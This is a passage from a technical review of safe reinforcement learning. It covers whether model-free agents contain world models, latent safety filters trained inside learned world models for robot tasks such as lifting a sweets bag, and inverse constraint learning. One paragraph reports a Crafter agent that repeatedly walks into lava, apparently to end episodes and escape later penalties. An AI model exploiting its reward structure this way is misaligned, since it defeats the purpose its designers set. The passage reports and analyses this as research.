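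The implicit safe set algorithm also doesn't fit the usual meaning of "model-free" for neural-network methods, since it queries a dynamics model every time it checks an action. Zhao and colleagues use "model-free" to mean that the user doesn't have to write down equations, which is an advantage when a simulator exists and its equations are too complicated to analyse. Their later survey classifies the algorithm under "black-box dynamics", which is a better description. A reader who sees "model-free" and "zero violations" together could wrongly conclude that a robot can learn safely in a world that nobody has modelled.

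Some systems learn on real hardware, and Vandergrift and colleagues cite examples from robotics, recommender systems and the cooling of data centres. But robots that learn this way often rely on prior knowledge too. According to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method called ATACOM has improved existing policies on a real air hockey robot. ATACOM restricts the robot to actions that respect constraints on its state, which an engineer has to specify first. *SLAC* (2025) also trains on a real robot, but the robot chooses from a set of actions that it learned in simulation, where it was penalised for collisions, excessive force and abrupt movements. *SafeExplorer* (2026) aims to make training on physical robots safer, but the falls it prevented were all simulated, and it relies on a safe region that an engineer designed by hand.

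A model-free method that learned without a simulator or prior knowledge could make many unsafe mistakes. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) tests DrQ-v2, a model-free algorithm that learns from images, on a driving task in which leaving the road for the grass is unsafe. Trained directly in the task environment, DrQ-v2 spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance, and it still sometimes drove onto the grass afterwards. The environment was a simulation, so these mistakes did no harm.

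*Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls by a light, physical two-legged robot over the whole study, on surfaces that included concrete pavements and unpaved roads. Two falls caused damage, from loose screws and glue, and after most of the others the robot was walking again within 3 to 5 seconds. A robot this sturdy could survive some mistakes while learning. But its controller had learned to walk in simulation, so the 38 falls don't include those that happened during that training.

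## Does a capable model-free agent learn a world model anyway?

A policy can contain implicit knowledge of the dynamics, such as how strong a car's brakes are. If every capable agent had such knowledge, engineers might be able to extract a dynamics model from a model-free policy and use it to check the policy's safety. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that agents need an internal model to achieve a wide enough range of goals. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

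### The theorem

The theorem is about goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal along with the current state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can have alternative sequences, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

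Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and that its policy is deterministic. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. It doesn't matter how the agent was built or what it learned from.

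Under these assumptions, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For any δ below 1, this bound goes to zero as n grows. Even an agent that does much worse than the best policy must therefore contain an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 on deep enough goals.

### How a choice reveals a probability

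The proof works by asking the agent either-or questions. Suppose a robot sometimes slips when it steps onto a certain wet tile, and we want to know how often. We give it this goal: either turn left first and then slip at most k times in ten crossings, or turn right first and then slip more than k times. The turn itself has no effect on the slipping, but it commits the robot to one of the two alternatives. If the true probability of slipping is 0.3, the chances are:

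| k | At most k slips | More than k slips | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 3, and 3 slips in 10 crossings gives the estimate 0.3. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate could be between 0.2 and 0.4. More crossings make the estimate more precise, but each one adds two sub-goals, so ten crossings need a depth of 21. Repeating the questions for every state, action and next state gives the full transition function.

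Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of these questions on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience. The average errors in the extracted probabilities included:

| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
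| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing goal depth beyond 50 hardly helped, probably because the agents' own knowledge was the limit. With 100 state-action pairs, 10,000 steps provide about 100 observations of each pair, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives a typical error of about 0.03.

The extraction worked well on average, even though all the agents did as badly as possible on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the dynamics from its experience and planned with that estimate, which the extraction then recovered from the agent's choices. The experiment therefore doesn't show that model-free training produces a model to extract.

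*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices, if δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. The second extension holds because the goals still refer to the true state, so a robot that can't feel itself slipping must still know how likely it is to slip in order to choose the better alternative. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the robot can observe.

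### Rare and irreversible failures

For a rare catastrophe, a small absolute error in the estimated probability can be larger than the probability itself. The table applies the bound to an agent with δ = 0. The last column gives the goal depth at which the bound guarantees an error of at most half the true probability.

| True probability | Largest error at depth 51 | Error relative to the probability | Depth for an error of at most half |
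|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 times | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.6 times | 73 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 times | 793 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 6 times | 7,993 |

A depth of 51 allows 25 crossings. If the robot slips less than about 2.7% of the time, the most likely result is no slips. An optimal robot therefore gives the same answers whether the probability is 0.02 or 0.001, and the estimate is zero. This limits what these questions can reveal, and a particular agent may know more. But Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited goal depth or a nonzero failure rate need not have learned every low-probability transition.

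For example, suppose a shortcut has a 0.1% chance of wrecking the robot each time, while a detour is always safe. A robot that has learned nothing about the danger and takes the shortcut ten times during a task still succeeds 99% of the time, so it meets the requirement for δ = 0.01 on that task.

Irreversible failures also violate one of the theorem's assumptions. The proof requires the agent to return to the same state after every attempt, whether or not it succeeded. A robot that slips can get up and try again, but a wrecked car can't return to the bend for another attempt. Resetting a simulator after a crash avoids this problem only if the goal continues after the reset, and training usually ends the episode at a crash.

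Some information about irreversible failures could still be extracted. Cifuentes uses simpler goals with only two alternatives. The agent could either crash on the first attempt or complete m attempts without a crash, so the bad outcome needs to happen only once. If the crash probability is p, the two alternatives succeed with probabilities p and (1 − p)^m. For p = 0.001, an optimal agent would prefer the safe attempts until m reached about 6,900. Its choices can therefore reveal a rare danger in principle, but only if it is competent at goals thousands of steps deep and is willing to crash on purpose. Cifuentes's theorem still assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

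### Agents with short horizons or few goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no such model, even if it is optimal. To reach a given set of states in one step, it only has to pick the action most likely to get there. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal, so we can't infer the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The agent needs a model only when it has to achieve several sub-goals over several steps.

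Most safe reinforcement learning agents look further ahead than one step but have only one task and one failure set, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, studied how many goals an agent needs to learn before its Q-values determine the dynamics. In their setting, where the reward depends on the next state s′ and the goal g, the Bellman equation is:

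Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s′, g) + γ · V(s′, g) ]

Q-learning uses transitions to find Q-values. Letcher and colleagues do the reverse with P-learning, which keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts an estimate of the transition probabilities P until the two sides of the Bellman equation match. Each goal provides one equation for every state and action, and the unknowns are the probabilities of the possible next states. With stochastic dynamics, finding all these probabilities generally takes as many goals as there are states. With deterministic dynamics and finitely many states, one goal is enough for almost every reward function, because each possible next state then has a different value.

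The exceptions include some ordinary rewards. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, a square's value depends only on its distance from the exit, so Q-values can't be used to tell apart two squares that are equally far away. This is an example of value equivalence, in which different dynamics give the same values.

The safety value function has the same problem. A car that starts braking fully at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the wall, has V = 10 a second later, as does a car parked 10 metres from it. The agent therefore can't tell from the safety value of braking which of these states comes next. The value is enough for avoiding the wall, but not for predicting where the car will be or whether it would hit an obstacle that wasn't there during training. Also, Letcher and colleagues' theorems apply to discounted sums of rewards, not to the minimum over time that defines V.

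Their experiments used model-free agents trained with PQN, the fast version of Q-learning. On small grid worlds, near-perfect recovery of the world model took 1 goal with deterministic movement, 4 goals with wind and 20 goals with random teleportation. They also trained an agent to move a simulated two-joint arm to four positions. Its Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal on goals the agent had never seen, including reaching a particular joint velocity.

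This is the best evidence so far that a model-free agent can contain a usable dynamics model, at least for small systems. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Letcher and colleagues also trained one agent to drive an underpowered car to certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so they shared most of their error. That error could come from the agents or from the extraction method. The researchers have not tested the method on very large environments, and it doesn't cover partly observed environments or agents without Q-values.

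### Changed conditions

A model that is right on a dry road may be wrong on ice. In earlier related work on such changes, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs close to optimally under a large set of changes to that environment. For an optimal agent, this model matches the true one.

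Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a warning light on the dashboard always comes on when the road is icy. Transition probabilities can show that the light and the ice occur together without showing which causes the other. That is enough to pursue any goal while the light works, but if someone disconnects it, the agent has to know that the road can still be icy. A transition model extracted from an agent may therefore fail in the changed conditions that a safety check should anticipate.

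### Agents that are good at only some things

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent has a uniform failure rate over all goals. They consider deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal, and prove that for any δ below 1, any such agent that isn't optimal does worse than δ allows on some goal, possibly a very deep one. Small weaknesses can compound, so an agent that is 99% as good as the best policy at one sub-goal may be only 37% as good at a sequence of 100.

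This undermines the conclusion that a weak agent must have an accurate model if n is large enough, since an agent of this kind can't keep its failure rate below a fixed limit at every depth. It doesn't contradict the original theorem, which applies at a fixed depth.

Lu and colleagues propose to certify one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and check whether the agent does well on them. If it does, the error in the extracted probability is at most:

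1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ · P(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

In their experiments at n = 100, this gave a bound of 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. The improvement doesn't extend to rare events. For P = 0.001, n = 51 and δ = 0, the new bound is 0.0096, worse than the original 0.006.

Lu and colleagues also tested agents in a maze with 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, so that the task depended on those transitions, the agent consistently took near-optimal routes. When the task depended on transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. They make no claim about what an agent knows outside the certified transitions, since poor performance could come from a bad model or bad planning.

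### Whether agents use what they know

The theorems prove that a policy determines a model, but they don't prove that the agent uses one. An agent that looked up the right first move for every goal in a huge table would meet the theorems' conditions without planning. To find out whether an agent plans, researchers have to examine or change its internal workings.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban therefore violates the theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other, which makes it a useful test of whether planning can develop where the theorem doesn't apply.

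Bush and colleagues first looked for concepts relevant to planning in the network's internal activity, then studied how plans form there. When they changed the plans, the agent's behaviour changed too, which is evidence that the agent uses the plans rather than merely having activity that correlates with them. During training, the plans appeared at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time before a move. Its planning strongly resembled a parallel search running both forwards and backwards. The agent learned this with a generic model-free algorithm, and Bush and colleagues describe their result as the first mechanistic evidence that such agents can learn to plan.

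Other evidence concerns whether agents represent the world, rather than whether they plan in it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Wijmans et al. that found map-like representations in navigation agents. A dynamics model would have to predict the effects of each action as well as represent where things are.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested what a value function had learned about the rules of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They trained an agent with PPO, then changed one detail of a game state at a time and checked how the predicted value changed. A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of the tested states the value was highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present, compared with 25% if the ranking were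 random. The predicted value was also higher for a ripe plant than an unripe one in 99.3% of cases, and nearby water usually affected the value most when the agent was thirsty and in poor health.

This agent died in lava in 69% of 10,000 test episodes. The reward included a small penalty for losing health but none for entering lava, which ended the episode immediately. Just before entering the lava, the agent predicted a negative future reward in 72% of cases. Naderi and colleagues conclude that it was ending the episode to avoid later penalties. Alternatively, the agent may never have learned to avoid lava because it lost almost no reward by dying late in an episode. Either way, detailed knowledge of the game didn't make the agent safe. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, this behaviour stopped and the agent did better on the two hardest tasks.

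### Whether a safety check could read the model

Richens and colleagues see extracting an agent's world model as a possible solution to a safety problem. Model-free agents may become capable in environments that nobody can model well, but the theorem implies that a sufficiently general agent would contain the missing model. That model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when checking the agent would matter most.

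In practice, a safety check would need an agent that can answer the questions. A car trained only to reach its destination can't respond to a goal such as crashing more than three times in 25 attempts. P-learning avoids these strange goals, but it needs access to the agent's Q-values and usually several goals. The number of questions is also a problem, because the braking car's full transition table has 125 million entries. Even if a binary search found each switching point in five questions, checking every entry at 25 attempts each would take more than 600 million questions.

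The check would also have to establish that the extracted model is accurate. The error bounds hold only if the agent's failure rate is low, and measuring that rate requires knowing how well the best possible policy would do. Lu and colleagues' certification requires the true transition probability, or a reliable estimate of it, from a simulator, recorded data or targeted measurements. For a failure with probability 0.001, estimating that probability to within 0.0005 with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 real attempts, about 15 of which would end in the failure the check is supposed to prevent.

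## How are safety constraints learned inside a world model?

Engineers can also train a world model on recorded data and use it to work out what is safe, instead of extracting a dynamics model from a finished agent. This is most useful for failures that nobody can write as an equation. A distance sensor directly measures the braking car's margin, but no sensor measures how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. The motion of a soft bag and its loose contents is also very hard to describe with equations or simulate. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table.

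*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter, which works with the latent states of a world model. The filter needs recordings of a robot at work and labels for the images that show a failure.

### From recordings to a safety filter

Learning starts with recordings of camera images and the robot's actions. The robot can act skilfully, clumsily or at random, but some of the recordings have to end in failure. For the bag task, Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,000 recordings of a robot arm moving at random, another 150 in which it picked up the bag safely, and another 150 in which it spilled sweets. They labelled the failures by hand.

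The next step is to train the world model. An encoder turns each image into a latent state z, and a transition network predicts the next latent state from z and the action. For the bag task, the encoder was an existing image network, and only the transition network was trained. Each latent state had about 98,000 numbers, far too many for a grid.

A failure classifier then takes the place of the safety margin. This is a small network that computes a number ℓ(z), and training adjusts it to reduce this loss:

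average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

Here δ is a positive constant. If δ is 0.5, a safe image with ℓ = 0.2 adds 0.3 to the loss, while safe images with ℓ = 0.5 and ℓ = 5 add nothing. Training therefore makes ℓ positive for safe images and negative for failures, but it does little to determine how large ℓ is.

With ℓ(z) as the margin, a reinforcement learning algorithm learns a safety value function and a safety policy from the discounted safety Bellman equation. It trains only on rollouts from the world model, which researchers call training in imagination. Each rollout starts from the encoding of a recorded image, and the transition network predicts what follows. In a test with a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues stopped each rollout after 25 steps (1.25 seconds) to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the recorded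 data.

At run time, the filter encodes the current image, predicts the latent state after the proposed action and computes that state's safety value. If the value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. The threshold would be zero for an exact value function, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 for the bag task to allow for errors.

If the world model predicts several possible next states, the equation averages their values, which can hide a small chance of disaster. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, instead train against the worst plausible prediction, which reduced the failure rate on a real robot arm from 44% to 13%.

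### A model-free learner inside a learned model

Nakamura and colleagues used a version of Deep Q-Network to learn the safety values for the car and DDPG to learn them for the robot arm. Both are standard model-free algorithms that could learn in the same way from a simulator or a real robot. Here they learned only from transitions predicted by a learned dynamics model, so the system as a whole is model-based.

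The world model has the same role as the simulators discussed earlier, but it learns to predict failures from real ones in the recordings. Nakamura and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the filter can only protect against outcomes that the world model can predict. Collecting real failures is cheap when it means spilling 150 bags of sweets, but it would be expensive if it meant wrecking 150 cars.

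### How well the filter worked

The first test was a simulated car that moved at constant speed and had to steer around a circular obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so Nakamura and colleagues could compute the true safe set on a grid. They trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random driving, in which each observation was a small image and the car's heading. The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for a filter trained with the exact state and dynamics. From 250 starting states where a crash was avoidable, the image-based safety policy avoided it in 240 and the policy with exact information in 246.

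In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a problem only at step 28, when they had fallen.

The task policy came from Dreamer, an algorithm that trains policies inside a world model, and its reward included a penalty for knocking over a red block. The researchers compared their filter with SQRL, which estimates the risk of a future failure and intervenes when the risk exceeds a limit. Each method had 50 trials:

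| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter had the fewest failures without leaving any task unfinished, but it still failed in one trial out of five. SQRL was very sensitive to its risk limit. Halving the limit prevented few more failures and made the arm stop before finishing the task in most trials.

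The bag task used a real robot arm. To produce an unsafe task policy, Nakamura and colleagues recorded people lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, and trained a policy to imitate them. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. Adding the filter reduced this to 4 of 15, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter did not interfere with a policy that had learned a good grasp, which spilled one sweet in 15 trials both with and without it. When a person operated the arm, the filter stopped a sharp lift from the closed end, slowed sideways movements and permitted a lift from the open end.

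### Where the failure labels enter

Failure classifiers on latent states existed before this filter. *LS3* (2021) trained one to estimate the probability that a latent state violates a constraint, and *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) trained a safety predictor together with the latent dynamics. In simulation, Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier along with the world model, but on the real arm, they trained it afterwards.

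The choice can matter a great deal, as Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found in a simulated maze, where a ball had to roll past a block that was visible only in the camera image. They compared a classifier on a finished world model, a world model trained with the safety labels, and a separate encoder trained on the labels alone. They set each filter's threshold so that it accepted about 2% of unsafe actions:

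| Where the labels enter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the finished world model | 30% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all its episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder. The difference probably arose because the world model's encoder had learned to predict its own next latent state and had dropped the block from its representation. Adding the labels to its training changed little. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, so a different design may work better on other tasks.

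Labelling by hand takes time, and Nakamura and colleagues suggested that models trained on both images and text could do it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven such models on 250 images that showed failures and 250 that did not. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 76% of the images correctly but detected only 56% of the failures. Another model detected 86% of the failures but also flagged 64% of the harmless images. A filter trained on labels that miss nearly half the failures would learn to treat many failures as safe.

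### Constraints specified by a picture or a sentence

The bag filter learned one definition of failure. If a user also wants the robot to keep sweets off the left side of the table, someone has to train a new classifier and value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint at run time with an image of the outcome to avoid.

The method encodes the user's image as a latent state z_c and measures how similar the current state is to it. The margin is the negative of this similarity, so it falls as the scene resembles the forbidden one more closely. A threshold calibrated on labelled pairs of images sets how much similarity counts as failure. The value function V(z; z_c) takes both latent states as inputs. During training, the program picks random images from the recordings and treats each as the constraint, so a single network learns to avoid many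 outcomes.

The world model's own measure of similarity did not work well, because two images can have similar encodings for reasons unrelated to the failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network, the failure projector, to make similarity match the physical distance between the car's positions, or between the objects on a table. In a simulated car task, the filter with the projector misclassified 8% of unsafe states as safe, averaged over 50 constraint images, compared with 48% without the projector. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle was somewhat more accurate, misclassifying 4%. But the flexible filter's safety policy did about as well, avoiding failure from 92% of safe starting states compared with 91% for the fixed filter.

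Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, replaying 30 movements towards regions shown in constraint images. With AnySafe, the sweets were within the threshold distance of the forbidden region less than 2% of the time. The researchers also tested three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When the user's constraint image showed a place between two of these regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

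AnySafe assumes that the constraint image resembles something in the world model's training data, so a user can't forbid an outcome that the recordings never showed. It also needs more detailed labels than a yes-or-no classifier does. For the sweeping task, these labels were the objects' pixel positions in 300 recordings.

A constraint would often be easier to specify with a sentence than with a picture. Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter that takes instructions such as "avoid the milk box" along with camera images. They trained it in a simulator with a distance-based margin, not inside a world model. When a robot arm had to place a block without touching the named objects, the filter reduced collisions from 76% of episodes to 46%, but the arm's success rate fell from 100% to 40%.

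One test measured whether the filter responded to the instruction or avoided every object. When the controller steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched it in 26% of episodes if the instruction named it and in 74% if not. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%. The filter therefore distinguished clearly between named and unnamed objects when they were familiar, but only slightly when they were new.

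### Why these values make poor barrier functions

The first latent safety filter switches between the task policy and the safety policy. On the bag task, switching can prevent the spill but also keep the robot from ever lifting the bag. A control barrier function would allow smaller corrections. It would accept an action only if the action kept the safety value at or above a fraction α of its current level, as in Oh and colleagues' filter. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found two reasons why the learned safety values are unsuitable for this.

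A barrier filter acts like a switching filter when only the sign of its margin is informative. Suppose the braking car's margin comes from a classifier that outputs 1 for every image without a crash and −1 for every image with one. The safety value is then 1 wherever the car can still stop and −1 everywhere else. If the car is at 60 metres and moving at 20 m/s, coasting for one second takes it to 40 metres, where it can only just stop. The value is 1 before and after, so the filter accepts the action and has to brake fully from then on. If the margin were distance instead, the value would fall from 20 to 0, and with α = 0.9 the filter would correct the action.

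Nakamura and colleagues relate the steepness of the two functions through their Lipschitz constants. Let L_ℓ be the constant of the margin, L_V that of the discounted safety value and L_f that of the dynamics. If γL_f is below 1, then:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) }

A smooth margin therefore guarantees a smooth value function. The theorem only sets an upper limit on how steep the value function can be, so it doesn't prove that a steep margin always makes the value steep. The evidence for that comes from the paper's experiments. The condition on γ is also restrictive. For the braking car with steps of a tenth of a second, L_f is about 1.05, so the theorem applies at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99.

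The other reason is that the critic learns mostly from the safety policy's rollouts, and a policy trained only to avoid spills may never grasp the bag. At run time, the filter needs values for the task policy's actions, such as gripping and lifting, which are rare in those rollouts.

LatentCBF addresses both problems. To smooth the margin, it samples random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states during training and penalises any slope that differs from a chosen value. The margin then changes gradually between the two groups, while another term in the loss keeps its sign correct. This needs no labels beyond the original yes-or-no ones. To improve the critic's data, LatentCBF takes half of the rollouts from the safety policy and half from a task policy. The engineer therefore needs a suitable task policy before training the filter, whereas the original filter could be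 trained without one.

In a simulated car task, smoothing reduced the largest one-step jump in the margin by 86%. Replacing the switching filter with the barrier filter then reduced the average correction by 45%, compared with 13% without smoothing. However, the switching filter made larger corrections with smoothing than without it. Compared with the original switching filter, the smoothed barrier filter reduced the average correction by about 27%, from 1.5 to 1.1. No trial with the smoothed filter ended in a collision, whereas 59% of trials without a filter did.

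The improvement on the real bag task was easier to see. The researchers ran 60 trials with each filter, from three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smoothed margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only the smoothed barrier filter also helped the robot complete the task. Its remaining failures to lift all came from one starting position, where the filter sometimes moved the arm into situations that the task policy had not learned to handle. The mix of training data also affected the results. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe movement, a barrier filter whose critic had not learned from task rollouts moved the arm erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

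LatentCBF also uses less of the world model at run time. The original filter predicts the next latent state and then computes its value. LatentCBF computes Q(z, a) directly, so it needs the world model's encoder but not its transition network, although it still learns the values by training in imagination. It can check 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds. Predicting the next state first took 115 milliseconds for 30 candidates, and the GPU ran out of memory at 50.

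### One filter for several robots

A filter trained for one robot may be wrong for another, even if both perform the same task near the same obstacle. Two arms can move their grippers along the same path while their elbows sweep through different spaces. *CrossSafe* uses a single value function and safety policy for several two-armed robots. It represents a robot as a list of its moving parts, with each part's position, speed, orientation and relation to nearby objects, so the same network can process robots with different numbers of joints.

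CrossSafe builds on a pretrained encoder but learns from simulator rollouts, with the distance to the obstacle as its margin. It is a latent safety filter without a learned dynamics model. The experiments covered five robots and five tasks, always with an obstacle in the way that the motion planner ignored. The researchers trained on four robots at a time and tested on all five:

| | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed |
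|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| With the filter, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| With the filter, new robot | 49.8% | 29.4% |

Some of what the filter learned transferred to new robots, but it still allowed collisions in half of the episodes. The filter reduced collisions from 66.0% to 60.4% for the Franka-Panda, which has seven joints per arm where all the training robots had six, but increased them from 51.6% to 56.0% for another robot, Piper. Training on four robots instead of one reduced collisions on new robots from 54.4% to 49.8%, a small gain compared with the variation between models.

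Discounting may explain some of the remaining collisions. CrossSafe uses γ = 0.9 and acts 25 times a second. In the earlier chain example, a state five steps from certain failure looked safe at this γ. Five steps in CrossSafe last only a fifth of a second. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they have not yet tried the filter on real robots.

### Constraint, dynamics and safe set

These methods learn up to three different things, and each needs different data:

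| What is learned | For the bag | Data needed | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Sweets on the table count as a failure | Images labelled safe or failed | The user wants to avoid something else |
| Dynamics | How the bag and its contents move when the arm pulls | Recordings of observations and actions, including some that lead to failure, but no safety labels | The bag or the robot is different |
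| Safe set | Whether the arm can still prevent a spill | No extra labels if the program computes it from the other two | Either of the other two changes |

Tests of the first latent safety filter show why the distinction matters. Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter with Skittles bags and tested it with other bags. It worked with Skittles bags in new colours, but failed to prevent spills with two of three kinds of M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Sweets on the table still counted as a failure. The researchers attribute the spills to the transition network, which had no data on how the M&Ms bags move, although the encoder represented them as similar to the Skittles bags. In another test, they trained a car's world model on recordings without right turns. The filter then classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash, although the obstacle had not changed.

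Evaluating the constraint also takes less information than determining the safe set. In AnySafe's car task, position alone determines whether the car is in the forbidden region, so the failure projector discards the heading. But whether the car can still avoid the region depends on its heading too. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the value function only the projected states, the safety policy avoided failure from 50% of safe starting states instead of 92%.

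Researchers can also label the safe set directly. In the maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues labelled an action unsafe if the ball hit something during the action or while braking afterwards. Such labels already include the effect of the dynamics, but someone has to run the braking manoeuvre to assign them, because a single image is not enough. The labels also apply only to a robot that brakes in that way.

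Researchers sometimes learn a safe set when they mean to learn a constraint. Inverse constraint learning uses demonstrations without failures to infer what an expert is avoiding. The learner looks for states that the expert never entered, even though they would have earned more reward. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, this method recovers every state from which the expert could not have avoided failure, not just the failure states themselves.

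The braking car shows why. Suppose all the demonstrations come from skilled drivers whose brakes deliver 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, none of them is ever less than 40 metres from the wall. They could be avoiding only the wall itself or every state with d below v²/10. Both rules lead to the same driving, so no number of safe demonstrations can distinguish them. The proof also assumes that the experts visit every state from which they can avoid failure. With fewer demonstrations, the learner may forbid safe states because no expert visited them.

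Qadri and colleagues confirmed the effect with two simulated vehicles that had to avoid the same obstacle. The learned constraint was larger for the less agile vehicle and resembled the set of states, computed on a grid, from which a collision was unavoidable. For a very agile vehicle, this set nearly coincides with the obstacle, which they think is why earlier experiments seemed to recover the obstacle itself.

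A constraint learned this way can therefore be wrong for another vehicle or road. A car with brakes of 8 m/s² can stop from 20 m/s in 25 metres, but the learned constraint would keep it at least 40 metres from the wall. On ice, where the car needs 100 metres, a filter that used the same boundary would accept 40 metres as safe. Recomputing the safe set for the icy road, with the learned constraint as the failure set, would give the correct 100 metres. But recomputing can't help the car with better brakes, because the learned constraint already excludes states it could safely use.

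Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints rule out. With drivers whose brakes deliver 5 and 8 m/s², the forbidden distance from the wall at 20 m/s would shrink from 40 metres to 25, and adding drivers with better brakes would shrink it further.

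## What happens when the learned model is wrong?

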